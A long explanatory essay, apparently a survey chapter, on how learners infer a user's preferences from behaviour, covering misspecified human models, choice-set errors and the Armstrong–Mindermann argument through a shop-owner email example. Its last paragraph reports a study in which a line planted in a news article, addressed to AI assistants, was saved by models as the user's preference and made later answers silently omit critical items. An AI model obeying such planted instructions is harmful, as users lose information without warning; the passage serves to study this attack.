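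Models have trouble acting out a false belief even when they are given the wrong answer it led to. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) asked seven open models to play a pupil who had given a wrong answer in mathematics. A teacher then explained the pupil's actual misunderstanding, explained a different one, or just said that the answer was wrong. A pupil with a real misunderstanding should correct the answer more often after the relevant explanation than after the other two kinds of feedback. Llama 3.3 70B switched to the right answer 91% of the time after the relevant explanation, 89% after the irrelevant one and 73% after being told only that the answer was wrong. The other models dropped the error about as readily.

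The prompts gave the models the wrong answer but not the misunderstanding behind it, so the models had to infer the misunderstanding. Each model's score was how much more often it corrected itself after the relevant feedback than after the other two kinds, on average. Training on examples of the desired behaviour raised this score by up to 0.56, from near zero.

Diagnosis, or inferring the misunderstanding behind a mistake, is closer to what the shop owner's assistant needs. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) generated artificial pairs of misunderstandings and wrong answers, and checked that the two matched. Models trained on these pairs got better at inferring a misunderstanding from a wrong answer, and at predicting the wrong answers a misunderstanding would cause. School mathematics is a favourable case because the right answer is known and teachers have catalogued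 the common errors. Even there, one wrong answer can have several causes, and *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) generates various lines of reasoning that lead to it. The shop owner's emails have no answer key, so the assistant cannot tell from the text alone that anything is wrong.

The AI also can't count on users to know their own habits. According to *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people preferred to have AI draft emails that took more effort to write, but believed they were choosing by urgency. A shop owner who explains why the deadline is missing could be wrong about the reason.

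## How far a wrong model of the user distorts what is learned

Once the behavioural model allowed for forgetting, the learner was no longer confidently wrong about the shop owner. But the improved model will still be wrong about something, such as how often the owner forgets. Researchers can keep refining the model and expect better inferences if small errors in it cause only small errors in the inferred reward function. If they can cause large ones, the inferred reward function could be badly wrong even when the model is nearly correct.

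Hong and colleagues are fairly optimistic about how far a wrong model of the user distorts what is learned, whereas Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate find that inverse reinforcement learning is very sensitive to errors in the model. Their theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions and measure error differently.

### A model that is wrong only where it matters

Hong and colleagues compare the person's true policy with the assumed one using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical and grows as the assumed policy gives lower probabilities to what the person does.

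The first theorem shows that a slightly wrong model of the user can lead to a very wrong inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations and any divergence above 0, however small, there is a possible person who would be likely to give those demonstrations and who stays within that divergence of the assumed model. For that person, the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof requires actions that vary continuously, such as joystick movements.

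In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner has to work out whether the person likes high or low numbers. Suppose the person likes low numbers, but people who do also enormously overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The learner's model leaves this out, yet if the interval is narrow enough, the model still describes their behaviour almost perfectly. The only demonstration happens to be a choice of 1, so the learner wrongly infers that the person likes high numbers.

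Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist, because the bias would have to affect exactly the observed actions and leave nearly identical ones alone. An old email template has a somewhat similar effect, since it makes one exact wording far more likely without affecting similar wordings. But an owner who uses the template all the time is far from the assumed model, so the mismatch is large.

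### When the error stays in proportion

Their second theorem limits the average error:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

θ* is the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones, while π* is the person's true policy and π̃ the assumed one. The average on the right is over the situations the person encounters. If the divergence halves, the upper bound on the squared error also halves.

The theorem requires both policies to be "strongly log-concave" in the reward parameters. This means that if the logarithm of an action's probability is plotted against a reward parameter, the curve bends downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. The curve then has at most one peak, so an action is never evidence for two separate ranges of the parameter. Hong and colleagues give the intuition that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.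 Their counterexample is a small grid where going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

Suppose θ measures how much the shop owner wants the deadline in the reply, from −1 to 1. The true value is 1, and the owner follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.5, but the learner assumes β = 2. The owner includes the deadline 82% of the time, while the learner would expect 88% at θ = 1. The divergence is about 0.017 and c is about 0.34, so the squared error is at most about 0.10 and the error is at most about 0.32. With unlimited emails, the learner would infer θ = 0.75, so the actual error would be 0.25.

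The forgetful owner violates the theorem's condition, because as the owner's wish to include the deadline grows, the probability of an omission levels off near 80% instead of falling faster and faster. Even if the theorem applied, its limit would be too loose to help. The divergence from a model without forgetting is 1.3, so the theorem would limit the squared error to about 6, but the squared error on a scale from −1 to 1 can never exceed 4.

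Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence itself is at most proportional to the size of the mistake when a person misjudges the environment or is more short-sighted than the learner assumes. But the constant of proportionality can be very large. In one of their grid worlds, if the person's discount factor γ is 0.97 and the learner assumes 0.98, the upper bound on the divergence is about 670.

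Actual errors were much smaller in their experiments. In the grid worlds, the learner had to infer how much a person valued a distant goal when a nearer, less valuable stopping point was available. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and others were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, the learner had to infer where the pilot wanted to land. Some simulated pilots misjudged the engines, and others had not finished learning to fly. Small divergences went with small reward errors throughout.

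The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them and gave the learner a series of models of the player, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred the landing site.

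These tests suggest that ordinary biases do not behave like the contrived one in the first theorem. But in every test the learner had to infer only a single number, and it had plenty of data. Each simulated Lunar Lander dataset contained 10,000 observations, and in the grid worlds the learner was given the exact long-run frequency of every action.

### What each standard model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked when a learner with a wrong model of a person can still learn an acceptable reward function. Their looser standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. They assumed unlimited data, so the learner knows the person's policy exactly.

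The table includes maximum causal entropy, a relative of Ziebart and colleagues' method in which the person trades reward against keeping their choices random.

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if the best policies must match | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None, and it can fail even when the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
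| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann entry under the looser standard implies a cutoff for how often the shop owner can forget the deadline. An owner with β = 2 who wants the deadline in includes it 88% of the time when they think of it. If they forget it less than about 43% of the time, it still appears in most replies, and a learner with unlimited emails will correctly infer that the owner wants it in. If they forget it more often, the learner will infer the opposite. Even below 43%, the learner can misjudge how much the deadline matters compared with other things, such as keeping the email short.

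The polite owner with seven emails looked indifferent to a learner that assumed β = 10 because that learner could only choose among preferences of −1, 0 and 1. In Skalse and Abate's result, a wrong β is tolerable because the learner can rescale the reward. At β = 10, a preference for politeness of about 0.18 fits six polite emails and one rude one well.

### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that no standard model tolerates an error in the discount rate, however small.

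For example, a traveller can go straight to a destination or stop at a cafe on the way. One reward function gives 0 for everything. Another gives 9 for reaching the cafe and −10 for leaving it one step later. With a discount rate of 0.9, the −10 counts as −9, so the detour is worth nothing under either function, and a learner that assumes this rate cannot tell which function the traveller has. But if the traveller's discount rate is actually 0.89, the second function makes the detour worth 0.1. If the amounts are 9,000 and −10,000, it is worth 100. An error of 0.01 in the discount rate can therefore have an effect on the reward that has no upper limit.

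Estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so errors much larger than 0.01 are likely. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a correct model may not be enough if people discount hyperbolically.

The learner can also be wrong about what the person expects to happen, for example by missing that the owner believes every receipt shows the deadline. Skalse and Abate prove that small errors of this kind can lead to very different reward functions.

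A 2024 sensitivity analysis measures the distance between two reward functions, from 0 if they rank all policies the same way to 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. A learner that assumes the wrong discount rate or the wrong model of the environment cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated reward functions.

When the observed behaviour differs only slightly, the learner cannot guarantee any distance below 1. Suppose one owner values politeness at 0.01 and another at −0.01. With β = 2, the first is polite 50.5% of the time and the second 49.5%. Their preferences are opposite, but their behaviour is so similar that it would take about 27,000 emails to tell them apart with 95% confidence. Ruling out weak preferences does not remove the problem, because a reward function can contain large amounts that cancel out, like those at the cafe, plus a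 tiny preference.

This last result is less serious than it sounds, because the 0-to-1 scale ignores how much is at stake. An owner who values politeness at 0.01 loses very little if the assistant gets it wrong. But someone who chooses almost at random may care a great deal and be very unreliable. If β is unknown, the learner cannot tell these two cases apart.

### Typical errors and worst cases

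Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the ordinary distance between reward parameters. Multiplying a reward function by ten produces a large distance without changing how it ranks policies, while preferences of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close together but have opposite consequences. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume there is a single best-fitting reward function, which is rarely true in practice, and leave the log-concavity condition mostly unexamined.

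Skalse and Abate acknowledge that considering only the worst case is a weakness of their approach. A single pair of reward functions is enough for a model to fail their test, even if the learner would do well with most others. Such a pair can include values few people hold, such as 9,000 for arriving at a cafe and −10,000 for leaving it.

A learner that ruled out such reward functions might avoid the problem. Skalse and Abate (2023) note that an error in the discount rate can become harmless if only one step in the environment carries any reward. Hong and colleagues' experiments were similarly restricted, because the learner had to find one number and could not infer large rewards that cancel out. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a learner can safely assume about what people might want. A narrow set of candidate reward functions prevents bizarre inferences, but the learner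 cannot find the true reward function if it lies outside the set.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites work by Skalse and Abate and by Hong and colleagues as evidence that inferring rewards is brittle. That is a fair summary of Skalse and Abate, but Hong and colleagues mainly conclude that better models of people lead to better inferences.

### Replies the owner did not know were possible

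A learner with a correct model of how a person chooses can still infer the wrong preferences if it is mistaken about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet next to it will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

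Suppose the shop owner sends five customers a return label to print, believing the only alternative is to let customers arrange the return themselves. The courier also offers a code that customers can show on their phones, which would be easier for everyone, but the owner has never heard of it.

The learner considers two hypotheses. For an owner who wants returns to be easy, the value rises by 1 at each step from no label to a printed label, then a code, then home collection. An owner who wants to discourage returns has the reverse preferences. With β = 2, the learner's conclusion depends entirely on which options it assumes the owner had.

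| Options the learner assumes | What five printed labels suggest |
|---|---|
| No label, printed label (correct) | Returns should be easy, by 22,026 to 1 |
| Printed label, code | Returns should be awkward, by 22,026 to 1 |
| No label, printed label, code | Nothing either way |
| No label, printed label, code, home collection | Returns should be awkward, by 22,026 to 1 |
| Printed label only | Nothing either way |

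In the second row, the learner has added an option the owner did not know about and left out the one they rejected. Freedman and colleagues found this combination the most harmful. They randomly generated sets of options in four grid worlds containing lava, with 24 cases of each kind of error, and calculated regret relative to a learner that knew the true options.

The learner's average regret was 0.23 when it wrongly believed the person could choose the best option but also accounted for all the options the person really had. When it left out some of those real options, the average regret was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7. In one example, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner thought the person could also have taken shorter, safer routes, and it didn't know about the other bad route, so it concluded that the person wanted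 a long walk through lava.

Most errors did no harm because the learner usually ended up with the same plan, and the median regret was 0 for every kind of error. Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors cancel out on average. The expected regret is 0 if the person would make the same choice from their real set of options as from the set the learner assumes, and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped.

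They suggest that learners should err towards assuming a large set of options, which makes them less likely to leave out an option the person rejected. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, someone uses a joystick to make a robot arm carry a cup of coffee and cannot avoid spilling some. A robot that assumes the person could have made any movement infers that they wanted to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that if people always pick the best option they have, overestimating their options can teach the robot the wrong reward, while underestimating them at worst teaches it nothing.

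The table supports both sides. Including the option the owner rejected prevents the reversal in the second row, as Freedman and colleagues would expect, but adding home collection, which the owner also doesn't know about, brings it back. Jonnavittula and Losey propose comparing each demonstration only with similar or simpler alternatives, such as clumsier versions of the same movement. For the shop owner, that would mean comparing the printed label with no label, which gives the right answer.

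Their advice seems better suited to language models, which can write many more replies to a customer than most shop owners could think of. A learner will often overestimate the owner's options if it assumes the owner rejected every reply it could write. DITTO does something similar, because it labels the owner's reply as better than every reply the model writes, including ones the owner never thought of.

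### Differences the user did not notice

People can also know both options but miss the difference between them. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are about equally good from those that are hard because the important difference is difficult to see. People choose close to 50–50 in both cases, so standard methods rate the options as about equally good in both.

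A wrong model of the user can reverse a ranking even when most people choose correctly in every comparison. Suppose reply A is better than B, and B is better than C. A's advantages are hard to spot, so people choose it over each of the others only 60% of the time. B is visibly better than C, so people choose it over C 88% of the time. No set of scores can match all three percentages under the Boltzmann formula, and the scores that fit best put B first. Xing shows that collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not fix this. Xing also found inconsistencies of this type in votes from Chatbot Arena that were too large to be sampling noise.

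A bigger language model would not necessarily help either. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that because DPO explains every choice by a difference between two scores, it has an error that depends on how far such three-way comparisons fail to add up. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that if a model is not flexible enough to represent the true reward, DPO can reverse preferences even with unlimited data from people who follow the Boltzmann formula exactly.

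### Five emails instead of unlimited data

Most theorems about behavioural models assume far more data than a user will supply. Skalse and Abate assume the learner is given the person's exact policy. Hong and colleagues assume that a learner with the correct model would recover the true reward from the same demonstrations. Their proof also replaces an average over those demonstrations with its long-run value, which may be reasonable with 10,000 observations but not with five.

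An owner who is polite 88% of the time will write five polite emails out of five about half the time, and four out of five about a third of the time. From the emails alone, the learner would estimate a rate of 100% or 80%. Skalse and Abate point out that estimating a policy from samples itself introduces small errors in the observed behaviour. With only five emails, these errors will often be larger than the errors caused by a slightly wrong model.

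Log-concavity is also harder to satisfy when a reward function has many parts. If two replies are equally complete, the user's choice between them doesn't depend on how much they value completeness. The curve for the completeness weight is then flat, so c is 0 and the theorem sets no limit on the error. Methods such as LoRe, which describe each user with a few weights on shared reward functions, come closer to the conditions of Hong and colleagues' experiments, but only if those functions can express what this user wants.

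The results about discount rates matter less for writing an email, which is usually a single decision and not a long plan. But false beliefs about what customers already know still matter just as much.

Even if an owner's rate of forgetting is below the 43% limit, the learner can still reach the wrong answer from only five emails. An owner who forgets the deadline 30% of the time has about a 29% chance of leaving it out of at least three of the five. If the owner forgets 80% of the time, which is above the limit, more emails will only make the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

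When an assistant is wrong about the owner's options, very little data is enough to mislead it. In the example with the code, each printed label multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong conclusion by 7.4, starting with the first email. An assistant that knows about the code could avoid this by asking the owner whether they had heard of it.

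## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a mistake from a preference

So far, the assistant has gone wrong because it had too few emails or a wrong model of the shop owner. Even if it had unlimited emails and could predict exactly what the owner would write to any customer, it would not know whether the owner wanted the deadline left out.

Several reward functions can produce the same behaviour even when the behavioural model is correct. This is mostly harmless for an assistant that writes single replies. A more serious problem arises when the learner has to infer both the behavioural model and the reward function from the same behaviour.

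### What a correct model leaves open

A reward function is "partially identifiable" if even unlimited data would only narrow it down to a set of candidates. Skalse and Abate expect some ambiguity like this in any inference from behaviour, because people can do the same thing for different reasons. The size of the set depends on the behavioural model. It is usually smaller for an owner who follows the Boltzmann formula than for one who never makes mistakes, because random errors show how strongly the owner prefers one reply to another.

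Suppose β is 2 and the owner answers a request for the returns address politely 88% of the time. The learner can divide the logarithm of the odds by β and conclude that the polite reply is worth 1 more than the rude one. But the two replies could be worth 1 and 0, or 101 and 100. The data determine the reward only up to a term V(x) that depends on the prompt, as with DPO's implicit reward.

This makes no difference for single replies, because the assistant only has to compare replies to the same customer. V(x) matters in longer exchanges, where a reply influences what the customer writes next. If one reply tends to provoke a complaint and another a thank-you note, the assistant needs to know how much the owner minds complaints, and V(x) would contain that information.

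Researchers can often reduce this ordinary ambiguity by observing a person in more situations. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues, who narrowed down the reward by combining information from several environments. This works only if the model of the person's behaviour is correct.

### Any wish fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the behavioural model as unknown too. They call it a planner, p, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner covers everything that affects how a person turns wants into actions, including skill, false beliefs and forgetfulness. The learner knows the person's policy π in every situation and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. In the basic setup, the person always does the same thing in the same situation, but it can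 also represent behaviour that looks random.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So everything the owner has written is compatible with wanting customers to know the deadline, wanting to hide it, or wanting only to write about the weather.

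In Bayesian terms, the learner needs the probability of the behaviour under each reward function:

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p) · P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and P(p) is the probability of planner p before the learner sees any behaviour. Without P(p), the left-hand side is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is never imply what ought to be.

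The paper then constructs three pairs, each made of a planner and a reward function, using almost nothing beyond the policy. Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else. A greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and an anti-greedy planner picks the one with the lowest.

| Planner and reward function | What the pair implies about the shop owner | What an assistant would do to maximise that reward |
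|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Wants nothing and writes these emails regardless | Anything, since all replies are equally good |
| Greedy planner, R_π | Wants to send exactly these emails, typos included | Copy the owner |
| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | Wants to avoid sending these emails but always does the worst thing | Anything the owner would not write |

All three pairs predict the owner's emails perfectly. The second is close to what ordinary copying assumes.

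These pairs are strange, but two ordinary explanations of the same action can also involve opposite wishes. In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat it, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the hand ends and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large sum, and judge from his confidence that he has the winning cards. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

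If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether it calculated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but they would have to know which variable represented the cards. With a human Alice, they would have to know which patterns in her brain represented them.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. A learner could likewise prefer the simplest combination of planner and reward that fits the user's behaviour. To test this idea, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description.

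A short instruction ("apply p to R") turns any pair that generates the owner's behaviour, including the simplest, into the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. Each of those three is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair, so a preference for short programs does not reliably rule them out.

Preferring simpler explanations also does little to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so both pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour. Suppose the owner actually wants the deadline included and often forgets it. An almost equally short explanation is that the owner has the opposite preferences, wants the deadline left out, and includes it by mistake.

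Even if two explanations are "almost equally short", the small difference in length can matter. Under a prior that halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, a ten-bit difference makes the shorter one about 1,000 times more probable. But the true pair is not guaranteed to be the shorter one, because a planner that minimises costs is about as easy to write down as one that maximises benefits.

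To show that simplicity would mislead a learner, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be clearly more complex than the strange ones, which they conjecture. One of their reasons is that a sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to contain such details for this owner, whereas the three strange pairs contain hardly any information about bias.

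This is the weakest part of the argument. A sensible account of the owner is complicated, but so is the owner's behaviour. If the shortest program for that behaviour works by simulating wishes, habits and a poor memory, then the program already contains the sensible pair, and specifying that pair adds little length. The same argument would also seem to make simplicity useless for finding the laws of nature, because "at first there was nothing, and the laws then produced everything exactly as it happened" fits every observation in physics. Few people accept that conclusion.

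Armstrong points out in the post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, no data will change their relative probability, and a physicist can use either one for prediction. The choice between reward functions can matter, however, because two that predict the same emails can require opposite replies to the next customer. The result about opposites holds even if the conjecture is false.

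The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is enormously long. A program's shortest length in one language differs from its shortest length in another by at most a fixed constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as negating a reward function take little code. A learner could find the true pair by using an unreasonable language that favours it, but whoever chose that language would already have supplied the missing knowledge.

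Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. The greedy pair is slow because its planner has to run the policy once for every possible action. A prior that also favours fast programs might therefore exclude it, but would still allow the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex does not help either, because a learner could use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

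### How badly the assistant could do

Suppose the assistant includes the deadline with probability q. If the owner wants it included, including it is worth 1 and omitting it is worth −1. If the owner wants it omitted, the values are reversed. The average regret is 2(1 − q) in the first case and 2q in the second. Whatever q is, one of these is at least 1, which is half of the largest possible regret.

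The same holds for any decision. Regret under R is the distance from the best possible result. Under −R, the worst result under R becomes the best, so regret is the distance from that result instead. The two regrets add up to the gap between best and worst, so at least one of them must be half the gap or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. Since the owner's behaviour is compatible with both R and −R, the assistant cannot use it to guarantee a smaller regret.

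This is a worst case, and the average can be much better. If the assistant had good reason to think that 95% of such owners want the deadline included, always including it would give an average regret of 0.1. But that 95% estimate would have to come from something other than uninterpreted behaviour.

### Two owners who write the same emails

The forgetful and secretive shop owners are a more ordinary example. With four omissions and β = 2, the odds slightly favoured "wants it out" when the learner assumed a forgetting rate of 80%, and "wants it in" when it assumed 95%. At some rate in between, the two explanations are equally likely.

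Call the forgetting rate φ. An owner who wants the deadline in includes it only if they remember it and then choose the better reply, which has probability (1 − φ) × 0.88. An owner who wants it out, and never forgets, includes it by mistake with probability 0.12. These are equal when

1 − φ = 0.12 / 0.88 = exp(−2)

so φ = 1 − exp(−2), or about 86.5%.

At this rate, both owners leave the deadline out of 88% of their replies. Four omissions in a row have a probability of 0.60 under either explanation, and any longer sequence of omissions and mentions is also equally likely under both. If the learner's prior made forgetful owners twice as probable as secretive ones, that ratio would be the same after a million emails.

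Knowing the owner's forgetting rate would help unless it was 86.5%, but the learner has to estimate that rate from the same omissions. That equal point depends on β. It is 1 − exp(−β), or about 39% at β = 0.5. If the owner forgets every time, what they want has no effect on the emails, as with the indifferent planner, but here this applies only to one sentence in one kind of email.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proves a similar result for personal archives. If the same history is compatible with two cases that have different right decisions, any method that relies on that history passively is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

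The two owners would probably behave differently in other situations. If a friend pointed out the missing sentence, the forgetful owner would thank the friend and add it, but the secretive owner might also claim to have forgotten it. Under the theorem, an apology is also behaviour, so it is evidence of a mistake only if the learner assumes, reasonably, that people usually mean their apologies.

Behaviour becomes harder to interpret once the assistant influences it. If the assistant drafts replies without a deadline and the owner sends them, the outbox fills with omissions that the assistant introduced. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. They define overriding someone's reward function as putting the person in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret.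 This definition seems right, but we can apply it only if we already know the reward function.

### Christiano's lookup table

Christiano makes a related argument without theorems in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy problem because the usual practical obstacles are gone, but he thinks it is still wide open. He thinks it is very hard even when the person makes fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

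Researchers normally improve a model by checking its predictions against data. This cannot improve a model of mistakes, because the table already contains every correct prediction. Two accounts of the shop owner that make the same prediction for every email, but disagree about which emails were mistakes, will get the same score. Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, describes a similar problem for an AI that tries to learn a concept from people's examples. The explanation that fits the examples best is "the things the humans would give as examples", which includes the ones they gave by mistake. Steiner expects this to matter only when the AI is very smart and working outside its training conditions.

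Christiano doubts that psychology will easily supply the missing model. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he thinks the most likely one is "reproductive success", which does not help a user who wants an AI to answer their emails. Cognitive science might also conclude that the question is not well defined.

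He makes an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Running a company probably doesn't qualify. Such a model seems to be adequate for most of the shop assistant's work. The owner's emails show well enough how to greet a customer and explain the packing, and treating the odd typo as noise will do little harm. The deadline is difficult because the simple error model fails there, and nothing in the emails shows that it does.

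### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" to infer preferences, not that the task is hopeless. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot supply them. People evidently have some, since they judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, even though the theorem applies to them too.

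Methods that seem to escape the theorem contain assumptions of this kind. *More Than Irrational* (2025) assumes that irrational behaviour comes from imperfect memory, then infers people's memory limits from that behaviour. Abels and colleagues could estimate preferences and five faults together because they had chosen in advance both the faults and a model of how each agent's partner would behave. Under a different model of the partner, the same action can have a different value to an agent with the same preferences. The learner that Shah and colleagues tested failed almost completely until they gave it such an assumption, for example that people plan almost perfectly.

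An assistant could use regret as a general rule for spotting mistakes. Armstrong suggests in *Normative assumptions* that feelings such as "I shouldn't have done that" are one of the main reasons people believe they have particular wishes, usually the opposite of whatever they regret. Regretting a decision, rather than its outcome, also helps people see themselves as partly irrational. An assistant that used this rule and had some way to learn about the regret would recognise the rude email as a mistake, because the owner regretted it the next morning. The rule would not help with the deadline, since people don't regret an omission they have never noticed. A secretive owner might also express regret once a customer complained.

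Such rules might be far shorter than a full description of what someone wants. Under the heading *“Normative assumptions” need not be complex*, Armstrong argues that there is no reason in advance to think a procedure for extracting preferences must be as complex as the preferences themselves. The procedure only has to work on humans, so it can include many assumptions about how humans work.

Shared judgements are useful, but they do not settle every case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Slovic and Tversky, who found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Such disagreements may not matter much for the shop owner, since most people would agree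 that forgetting to mention a deadline is a mistake if the owner wanted to mention it. But they could not tell from the emails whether the owner wanted to.

Another response is to stop trying to identify the user's preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, instead of the preferences of a user or developer. A good shop assistant tells customers how long they have to return something, so the AI would do so too, whichever owner it worked for. This resolves the case without establishing what the owner wants. It gives less guidance on greetings or jokes, where a role permits many styles and personalization is meant to match the user's own taste. A reader of Christiano's post proposed instead protecting a person's agency whenever their preference is unclear, even if this satisfies their preferences less well.

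### What language models assume about people

A language model may already contain suitable assumptions. Steiner compares such background knowledge to vocabulary. With some gestures and broken Latin, someone could get an ancient Roman to pick out horses, because the Roman already has a word for them. Explaining potassium-40, a radioactive form of potassium, would take far longer, even though it is not physically very complicated. Similarly, "wants customers to know but keeps forgetting to say so" is a short phrase in English but a very long program in most programming languages. A language model might therefore be one of the special languages in which the sensible explanation is also short.

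*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) found that language models contain useful information about why people choose things. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, and probably does not care that Brown comes first in the alphabet. A standard preference model treats both differences as equally plausible reasons. The researchers had a language model list reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, condensed these into ten dimensions such as privacy or emotional depth, and modelled people's choices in terms of those dimensions. In tests with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, this method predicted new choices significantly better than using random dimensions.

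Ideas like these could help the shop's assistant guess that the missing deadline matters more than the missing courier name. But Wojtowicz and colleagues' learner still treats choices as expressions of preference, with some random noise. Knowing that deadlines matter to people does not show whether this owner left one out by mistake.

Models are less reliable when they have to name a preference from behaviour. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a paper on agents that act in physical settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified about 63% of preferences at the level of single options and 52% at the level of sequences. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested whether models could pick up preferences that users had only implied. Accuracy was 48.9% when the preference fitted a common stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. So the models do seem to bring in assumptions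 about people, and some of these are about what is typical. Like a prior from other users' data, such assumptions would make a model more likely to misread an owner who has an unusual but legitimate reason for leaving something out.

Assuming that users are rational is more worrying, because it makes the assistant more likely to interpret their mistakes as preferences. Liu and colleagues found that when models reasoned step by step about people's gambles, the more capable ones predicted more rational choices. Predictions from the small Llama 3 8B had a correlation of only 0.57 with the purely rational choice, well below GPT-4o's. The researchers suggest one possible cause is that books and news articles are edited to remove errors, so models learn from a record of human thought that contains fewer mistakes.

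Those models date from 2024, but later work on strategic games describes the same tendency. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews experiments on bargaining, cooperation and coordination in which language models were fairer than people, more cooperative, or closer to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing only their own choice. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) notes recent findings that more capable models reason towards this equilibrium and away from what people do. In its own tests, people contributed less to a shared fund as the game went on, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose. These studies concern how models play games themselves, which is not quite the same as how they interpret someone else's emails.

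*Remembered as Brief* (2026) shows what can happen when a model records a preference that the user does not have. Models summarised a local news article in which one line, addressed to AI assistants, planted a preference for brevity. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved it as the user's own preference every time. Their later answers left out a critical item in 93% and 84% of cases, compared with 21% and 7% after the same article without the line. At least 97% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing, because the planted preference also ruled out caveats.

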